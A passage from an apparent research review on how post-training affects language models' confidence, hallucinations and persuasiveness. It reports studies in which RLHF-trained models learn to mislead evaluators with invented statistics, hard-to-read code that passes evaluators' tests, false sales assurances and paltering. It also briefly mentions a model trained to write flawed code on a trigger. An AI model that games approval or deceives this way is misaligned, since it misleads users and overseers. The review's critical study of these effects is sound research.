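After eight passes, the ceiling prevented 850 errors, or 35%. The two versions differed only in the ceiling, so this is good evidence that unlimited margins can cause confident errors. But after a single pass, standard DPO had added only 15 errors and the ceiling made little difference. In other single-pass runs, a β of 0.05 produced 1,701 errors, and a β of 0.20 produced 1,595, which is fewer than before training. DPO's effect on confidence therefore depends a good deal on the number of passes and the value of β.

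The ceiling also leaves most of the problem unsolved. Even in the best result, the model made 1,480 such errors, while Mistral's base model made fewer than 100. The paper sometimes calls the starting model the base checkpoint, but it is the chat model.

For Qwen3-8B, the expected widening didn't happen. Standard DPO left the most likely first token about 2.2 logits ahead of the second, and the ceiling brought no benefit. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's high initial entropy. That explanation is awkward because their theorem predicts that the margin will grow without limit when the original model has high entropy.

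### Rewards for right answers

In the Tülu 3 series, errors rose again during RLVR, in which raters play no part. A simple calculation shows how an accurate checker can still produce overconfidence. Suppose a model has narrowed a question to two answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with 40%. If it gives the first with probability q, its average reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

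The expected reward in RLVR is highest when q, the probability that the model gives the first answer, is 1. The next-token penalty would be lowest when q is 0.6. Pretraining would therefore leave the model unsure, while RLVR trains it to give the first answer every time, which makes it confidently wrong on 40% of such questions.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) states that training for the highest average reward can put most of the probability on a single output. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that RLVR makes models much too confident in wrong answers. They also derive a conflict between changes that would raise accuracy and changes that would improve calibration. Their method, which trains the two separately, matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR and reduced overconfidence.

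*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) describes how reinforcement learning can also leave an existing error in place. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt earns zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The same usually happens when the right answer is rare. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares the scores of several attempts at each question. If the right answer has a probability of one in a thousand and the model makes 16 attempts, the chance that any of them succeeds is only 1.6%. Otherwise, all the attempts score zero and the model doesn't change.

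Li and Ng also compared six pairs of models on three tests of hallucination, including TruthfulQA, and found much higher rates in the reasoning models. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because only two of the pairs, DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, include a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which is a form of SFT. The models in a pair may also differ in other parts of their training. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning must keep entropy high so that the model can explore, and that this leads to hallucination. In the Tülu 3 series, however, first-token entropy fell during RLVR while confident errors rose.

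Li, Du and colleagues published a better-controlled comparison, *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, in July 2026. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first learned by SFT from a larger model's correct solutions, and the second by reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a larger model supplies target probabilities for each token. The researchers measured confidence by how sharply the probability was concentrated on the top few tokens.

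How well that confidence predicted success depended on when they measured it. Before any reasoning, its AUROC for predicting whether the model would solve a problem was 0.644 after distillation, 0.594 for the original model, 0.526 after SFT and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. The last figure is well below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means the model trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail.

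The ranking of the models changed after the reasoning was complete. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and chose the final answer by vote, counting either all the solutions or only the most confident tenth. Counting only the most confident tenth raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% after supervised fine-tuning and from 58.5% to 53.5% after distillation.

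So reinforcement learning can make a model's confidence in a finished solution more informative while making its initial confidence misleading. These results come from mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal whether an answer is right. They may not apply to facts such as a person's birthday, which a model can't work out by reasoning. AUROC measures only how confidence scores are ranked, so a model could do well on it and still be far too confident overall.

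### Restoring calibration

If the training objective causes the problem, later training with a different objective should reduce it. Xie, Liu and Yao tested this in *Know When You're Wrong* (March 2026) on Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained it further on seven tasks using SFT, GRPO or DPO. For questions with fixed options, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

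| Further training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT removed about four-fifths of the calibration error. The error also fell with GRPO and DPO, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, since this narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model stays as confident as before. Only DPO lowered the AUROC. These results are milder than the paper's summary, in which they write that both GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable.

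The training data in the SFT experiment covered the same seven tasks as the test and included examples of the model judging its own answers. A model trained on correct "Yes" and "No" labels learns directly how often it is right, which ordinary instruction tuning doesn't teach. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can restore calibration when the examples are chosen for that purpose. It doesn't contradict the Tülu 3 results, where SFT on a general mixture of requests made confident errors four times as common.

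Developers can also change the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes a method in which the model gives a confidence estimate with each answer, and the reward depends on both correctness and calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* sets out conditions under which such rewards encourage both. It also identifies a risk that training for calibration alone will reduce accuracy.

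The later stages do not always make a model less truthful. Becker and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on longer factual answers. Compared with the SFT version, the DPO version made more claims that their sources supported and declined more requests. The share of supported claims rose further after RLVR. A model could make fewer false claims and still be more confident in those that remain, but neither Becker and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report both how often a model makes false claims and how confident it is in them for the same series of checkpoints.

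## Whether the model knows that its answer is wrong

A model that gives a wrong answer may still hold information that contradicts it. Three different failures look the same from the outside. The model may never have stored the fact, such as a birthday that wasn't in its training text. More training text or a web search can supply a missing fact, but rewording the question can't. Or the model may have stored the fact and still given a different answer, as when GPT-4 defended false claims that it rejected in a new conversation. Time to reason, or training that improves recall, might then help. Finally, the model may lack the fact and answer anyway, even though its internal activity shows that the fact is missing. In that case, developers need to teach it to say "I don't know" when this signal appears.

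Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, argue that researchers should distinguish errors a model makes because it doesn't know the answer from errors it makes even though it does. They found the second kind in every model and dataset they tried. Different models also went wrong on different questions, so a detector works best when it is trained on examples from the model it will monitor.

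### Stored facts that models fail to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate the facts a model is missing from those it has stored but can't recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the part of the article before it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it without that text, two in each direction. For example, a model may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig there.

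The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. But they couldn't recall 26 to 34% of them without reasoning first, and they still couldn't recall 11 to 12% when they did reason. Small models often hadn't stored the facts at all. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, hadn't stored 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

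The two standards are unequal, which exaggerates the gap. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to have stored a fact, but all four to know it. Suppose it passes every test with a probability of 0.9, whether or not it has the article in front of it. If the results were independent, the shares of stored and known facts would be

$$1-(1-0.9)^2=0.99\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^4\approx 0.66$$

These figures are close to those for the best models, although the article makes no difference in this example. Real answers about the same fact aren't independent, so the true distortion is smaller.

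Other results from the study show more clearly that recall failures are real, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but couldn't directly recall, and only 5 to 20% of those they hadn't stored. Most models also did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. The study provides little evidence about the birthdays of private people, which Wikipedia doesn't contain.

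### Recognising a name

A model that lacks a fact may still have an internal signal that the fact is missing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks down the model's list of numbers for a token into a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning.

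The researchers first asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. For every feature they then computed

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where each f is the share of names of that kind on which the feature was active. The best features, in the middle layers, worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film "20 Angry Men", and another on the correctly spelled player and the real film, "12 Angry Men".

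These features came from the base model, but they also affected its chat version. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature to the chat model's activity, the 2-billion-parameter model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding this feature could also make it decline a question about a famous player, while adding the known-name feature could make it invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The added signal was about twice as large as the activity it was added to, so these results show what a feature can do rather than what it normally does. Removing the unknown-name feature from the model's weights, a better test of its normal role, made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

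This supports Schulman's assumption that a model has some internal sign of what it knows. The sign appears during pretraining, and later training seems to connect it to refusal. In the base model, the unknown-name feature also reduced later heads' attention to the name, so they extracted less information from it. The model's answer then depended mostly on what kind of word usually comes next.

Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Without the chat format, the model continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The same question in the chat format produced an apology and a statement that the model had no record of him. The chat format activated a group of "can't answer" features, so declining was the default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the default and let the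 model answer "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The same mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. DeepSeek-V3 may have invented birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai for the same reason, since his name appears on many papers. Nobody has traced that error, though.

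In the Karpathy case, the model had no warning to act on, because recognizing the name had switched it off. Training a model to respond to whether a name is familiar would therefore not prevent such errors. It would need a signal for whether it knows the particular fact. The circuit is also only part of the explanation, since activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. In addition, the researchers chose examples on which their method worked.

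### Reading correctness from internal activity

A more direct approach is to train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from a model's activity whether its answer is right. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that probes work better when they read a token within the answer itself than when they read the last token. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the useful token is in "Hartford". For Mistral-7B's chat version on trivia questions, a probe on the answer had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the last token and 0.75 for the best measure based on token probabilities.

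A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.76. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how hard the question is rather than whether the answer is true. The probes also did not detect a general sign of truth. When the researchers trained a probe on one task and tested it on another, it rarely did better than token probabilities unless the two tasks needed similar skills.

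Another of their experiments rules out question difficulty as the explanation. They drew 30 answers to each question from the model and used the probe to choose one. Where the model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one, the probe's choices were sometimes 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those made by the usual methods. Because all 30 answers were to the same question, the probe must have picked up something about the answers themselves. The model's internal activity evidently held information that its choice of words didn't reflect. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, where a model had perfect internal knowledge of an answer but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling.

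These probes are least informative about the errors most relevant to this report. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict what kind of mistake a model would make. The probes could identify questions on which the model gave many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but were much worse at identifying those on which it repeatedly gave the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers train the probe with labels they supply, and the model's later layers may not read the same pattern. To find out whether the activity matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's output changes.

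### Hallucination-associated neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, tried this with single neurons, the smallest units of the feed-forward parts. They collected 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. For every neuron j they measured its contribution while the model was writing the answer:

$$c_j=\frac{\lVert h_j\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

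Here h is the output of the feed-forward part, h_j is neuron j's contribution to it, and the bars denote the length of a vector. A classifier penalized for using many neurons then picked out those that best predicted a false answer. In all six models, fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to predict false answers. For Mistral-7B, the classifier was right 78.4% of the time on trivia questions, compared with 61.7% for a classifier using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

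Amplifying these neurons generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises, such as that cats have feathers, gave up correct answers when the user objected, and followed harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons drive a general tendency to give users what they ask for, which would link invented facts to sycophancy.

The researchers also argue that the neurons arise in pretraining. Classifiers trained on the chat models still detected false answers in the matching base models, with an AUROC above 0.86 for the Mistral models on trivia questions. In most of the models, post-training had also changed these neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. This is good evidence that a signal related to error exists before post-training. But it doesn't show that the neurons cause errors in the base model, because they changed the neurons'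 activity only in the chat models. Post-training could also change a neuron's inputs from earlier layers without changing its weights.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models. The classifier could again detect false answers, with an AUROC of 0.811 for Gemma 3 on trivia questions. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three question sets behaved much like neurons that were not selected. No neuron was selected for all three sets, and resampling the training data changed the selection considerably. "Hallucination neurons" are therefore better understood as convenient indicators of false answers than as their source.

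The causal effects were small. Silencing Gemma's nine selected neurons lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues count this as support for a causal role, but if the selected neurons produced false answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy. Accuracy may have dropped because the scoring counted refusals as wrong, which would penalise a more cautious model. Another possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron the classifier used, which may include some that favour right answers, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those linked to false ones.

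### Known facts that the answer ignores

Outsiders can't read the internal activity of large commercial models, but they can ask a model for the same fact in two ways. Hu, Tong and colleagues did this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), with a test called TrapQA. They paired scientists with similar careers and had Gemini write a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled one of them out. In a simple example from the paper, a physicist and university teacher "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. Two separate questions checked whether the model knew the deciding facts about each scientist.

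The table shows the error rates on 2,925 such questions, without web search.

| Model and setting | All questions (%) | Both facts right when asked alone (%) | At least one fact wrong (%) | Share of errors with both facts right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90 | 18.99 | 39.74 | 60.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22 | 2.62 | 28.86 | 36.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23 | 34.46 | 41.30 | 55.10 |
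| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56 | 6.04 | 27.89 | 45.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50 | 2.01 | 19.05 | 78.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15 | 2.59 | 27.27 | 80.43 |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76 | 7.91 | 34.52 | 57.56 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26 | 6.25 | 37.20 | 53.00 |

The last column is striking but flattering to the theory. Gemini knew both facts for 97% of the questions, so most of its errors were bound to fall there. The middle columns are more informative. Knowing the facts made errors much rarer in every model except DeepSeek without reasoning, but didn't eliminate them. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors at all. The models could therefore compare the candidates, and the difficulty lay in bringing the relevant fact to mind while choosing. (Gemini's low error rate may owe something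 to its having helped write the questions.)

Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often associations occur in the training text. Let π_s be the frequency of the association that leads to the wrong answer and π_* that of the association that leads to the right one. Let a_s and a_* be the probabilities with which each association, once active, produces its answer. Their theorem says roughly that

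$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*}\times\frac{a_s}{a_*}$$

If the wrong association is nine times as common as the right one and the two are equally decisive, the model will give the wrong answer about 90% of the time.

The formula has no term for how well each candidate fits the question, because the theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the choice between the two. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If the deciding fact made the right candidate 20 times as plausible as the wrong one, the odds of a wrong answer would fall from 9 to 9/20, and the model would be right about 69% of the time. Hu and colleagues say that the assumption is meant for candidates that rarely appear together in the training text, and that strong evidence in the prompt can overcome a frequent association. But then we can't use the theorem to predict which questions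 a model will get wrong unless we know how strongly the evidence affects the model's answer.

Hu and colleagues' check on fame also goes against the simplest version of the idea, that models favor the more famous scientist. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 at its high setting was wrong on 8.2% of them and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that particular associations, such as a name with an award, lead models to the wrong scientist, but they couldn't measure these associations because the training text isn't public.

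A second part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions whose prompts contain the information needed to answer them. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. Claude answered 16.2% of the questions wrongly, GPT 8.8%, Gemini 3.6% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain why a model would tell the user to leave the trailer behind. But some questions have more debatable intended answers, such as whether to message a busy lighting operator or speak to them in person.

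### Rare and familiar subjects

Other researchers have found almost no sign that models know the right answer. When Sadi and colleagues asked their models 111 questions again, the models got only 2 right. Those questions were about rare facts, whereas TrapQA's questions are about scientists with Wikipedia pages. This difference could explain much of the disagreement.

The best evidence for this comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues' *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer associated if it depended on the name more than right answers did on average, and unassociated if it depended on the name less. Their example of an associated error is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago",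 since Obama's name often appears with Chicago. An error is unassociated when, for example, a model says the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

For Llama, a probe on the last token separated unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the figure was only 0.69 for associated errors. Token probability scored 0.86 and 0.49 respectively. Llama also concentrated probability on a few words when it made associated errors, as it did when it answered correctly. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly shows whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. That would explain why Huang and colleagues learned so little from agreement between samples about answers above the 0.95 threshold.

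Part of this contrast follows from the definition. Cheang and colleagues classed errors as associated if they depended on the name as strongly as right answers do, so some similarity between the two is expected. But the researchers also found similarities in activity they hadn't used for sorting, which makes the result more convincing.

The kind of error depended heavily on the subject's popularity. Among the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%. The model usually lacks the right answer about a rare subject, but its internal state clearly shows that it is guessing. It is more likely to have stored the right answer about a familiar subject, but when it answers wrongly, its internal state can resemble that of ordinary recall.

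Still, even among the most popular subjects, about 70% of the errors were unassociated, so a mistake about a famous subject isn't necessarily hidden. Which facts count as rare also depends on the model. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of Calderon and colleagues' facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, though it directly recalled only 63.3% of those, compared with 84.6% for the most-visited fifth. A small model would lack many of the same facts. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing models of very different sizes, and some from how broadly researchers define knowledge.

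The difference affects how well developers can teach a model to decline. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, after which it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of the questions that led to associated errors, close to the 29.5% it refused among questions it would have answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the 28% only to 33%. For these errors, checking against an outside source looks more promising. On the scientist questions in TrapQA, detectors that relied on Llama 3.1 8B's activity or on the uncertainty of its answers had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.66, while one that could compare the answer with both scientists' profiles reached 0.987.

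## Whether training for approval makes models more convincing than correct

Readers who don't check an outside source, and raters who don't know the facts, have to judge an answer by how it sounds. If preference training improves how answers sound more than it improves their content, people may accept more false answers from the trained model than from the original. Raters' bias towards agreement and against doubt makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that the finished chatbot misleads anyone.

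### Approval and accuracy

The exact claim is that training for approval raises people's belief in a model's answers by more than it raises the share of answers that are right. Let c be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that people accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. Overall approval is then

$$\text{approval}=c\,t+(1-c)\,f$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people accept 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 55%. Training could raise it to 64% by making 80% of the answers right. Approval could also reach 64% with no gain in accuracy if people came to accept 58% of the wrong answers. A developer who sees only approval can't tell which happened.

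Measuring f before and after training isn't quite enough either. If training removes a model's obvious mistakes, people will accept a larger share of those that remain, even though no single wrong answer has become more convincing. A fair test compares wrong answers to the same questions from before and after training.

Token probabilities can't show whether a model has become more convincing, because readers don't see them. The rise in token-level overconfidence during post-training may have no effect on what people believe. Testing for an effect requires people to judge answers from the model before and after post-training without knowing which answers are right.

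### Wrong answers that evaluators accepted

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in that time. In the second task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

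The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

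| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF (%) | Wrong answers accepted, after RLHF (%) | Mistaken judgements, before (%) | Mistaken judgements, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

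Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues emphasise that the share of wrong answers evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programming. In both cases, evaluators accepted about 1.6 times as many wrong answers as before. The comparison covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the loss of easy mistakes doesn't distort it. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance.

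The evaluators were no less careful with programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After training, they were consistent, and they backed wrong answers with invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed every test an evaluator thought of. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

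When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being right rather than for winning approval, accuracy rose and evaluators accepted far fewer of the wrong answers. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

They also tried to catch the misleading programs with a probe on the model's internal activity. The method had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a signal. On the RLHF model, it did barely better than chance.

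### The missing stories

Much of this evidence is now in doubt. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on the experiment but found serious faults in its code, which they describe in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut the reading passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the passage text.

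The model usually couldn't find the right answer and the judge couldn't recognise it, so the model could only earn more reward by sounding better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Before training, Wen and colleagues' model already answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions.

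Chandna and colleagues then corrected these faults and reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model argue before it answered. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, though an appendix gives 36% to 70%. With the passage available to both models, the model being trained could earn a higher reward by answering correctly.

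Chandna and colleagues made one further check, which supports them less well. They kept the new model and the new order of argument and answer, but shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text does explain why the original model learned so little. But they define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that no longer happened. Although their summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, the text was still missing here, so the change of model or of answer order must have mattered too. Their definition is also narrower than Wen and colleagues' claim, which requires only that the reward rises and accuracy doesn't.

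The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the result.

Wen and colleagues reply that their set-up was realistic. They point out that popular software for reinforcement learning also cuts long texts, and that many companies, unlike the largest laboratories, can't afford to train on full documents. They hid the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article either. Hiding it was a reasonable choice for an experiment, but their paper didn't mention it and presented the results as what happens under ordinary RLHF. A developer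 would normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about.

For some questions, though, raters normally judge without the source, as when they compare two birthdays given for a little-known person. If a model trained on such comparisons also lacked the facts, it would be in much the same position as Wen and colleagues' reading model.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products whose developers trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

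They also didn't repeat the human part of the study. They argue that a model's wrong answers have to fool its reward model before they can fool people, so fixing the first problem should fix the second. That isn't certain, because a model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong. Their corrected model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how many of those answers people would accept. The original study still provides evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained with a judge that couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but its programming result may or may not hold up with better code.

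### An index of indifference

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling argued that RLHF makes chatbots indifferent to the truth. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this indifference. They compare what a model claims with the probability it gives the same statement when asked a multiple-choice question, which they treat as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

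Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is the correlation between belief and claim. If a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 and claims that only the first two are true, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that the third is true as well, r falls to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes also scores near zero, because lying is not indifference to the truth. An honest mistake keeps the index low too, because the claim still matches the belief.

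In the main experiment, a user in an imaginary shop asked for a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, and could see only the prices. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that the product lacked it, or was inconclusive. Liang and colleagues tested Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, and used another language model to classify the assistant's claims. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

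| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF (%) | Claimed the feature was present, after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing either way | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The three cases were equally common. The share of correct claims fell from 71% to 44%, counting "unknown" as correct when the information was missing. During the same training, the share of answers that evaluators gave the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. This is close to what we would expect if training for approval makes models more convincing than correct, although a satisfied customer may not have believed everything the assistant said.

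The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. Multiple-choice questions showed that the model's beliefs had changed much less than its claims. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. However, the relevant facts were in the model's prompt, so the result provides little evidence about facts that a model has to recall.

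They also conclude that RLHF increased deception most when the assistant had no information. That is true in percentage points, since false assurances rose by 64 points in that case and by 56 when the feature was absent. But the proportional increase was larger when the feature was absent, at nearly 6-fold compared with 4-fold.

Liang and colleagues also examined which kinds of misleading language were associated with poor choices by the evaluators. After RLHF, the most harmful was paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements would miss it. The loss associated with paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unsupported claims hardly changed.

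The index is an imperfect measure of indifference. It treats the probability of one answer token as the model's belief, but Kim and Kang's results suggest that rewording the question could change the figure. It is also undefined for a model that says yes to everything, because claims that never vary can't correlate with anything, yet such a model would seem as indifferent as any. The labels for paltering and similar faults are even less certain. People agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the model that did the labelling matched the majority human label in 70 to 90% of cases.

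The effects were smaller outside the shop. Across a broader set of 2,400 situations involving 100 kinds of assistant, the four types of misleading language that Liang and colleagues counted increased by about 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in the shop. These results show that rewarding approval can make a model less truthful, but they probably overstate the effect on a general chatbot, because a sales assistant rewarded for immediate satisfaction has an unusually strong incentive to say yes.

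### Models built to persuade

The largest experiments on convincing answers concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their views with those of a control group. A model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

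Most of the claims were accurate (81%), but some of the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

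Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model, but on changes in people's opinions rather than on which answer they preferred. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. As an alternative, they fine-tuned the chatbot on about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's minds. The table shows these and two other comparisons.

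| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
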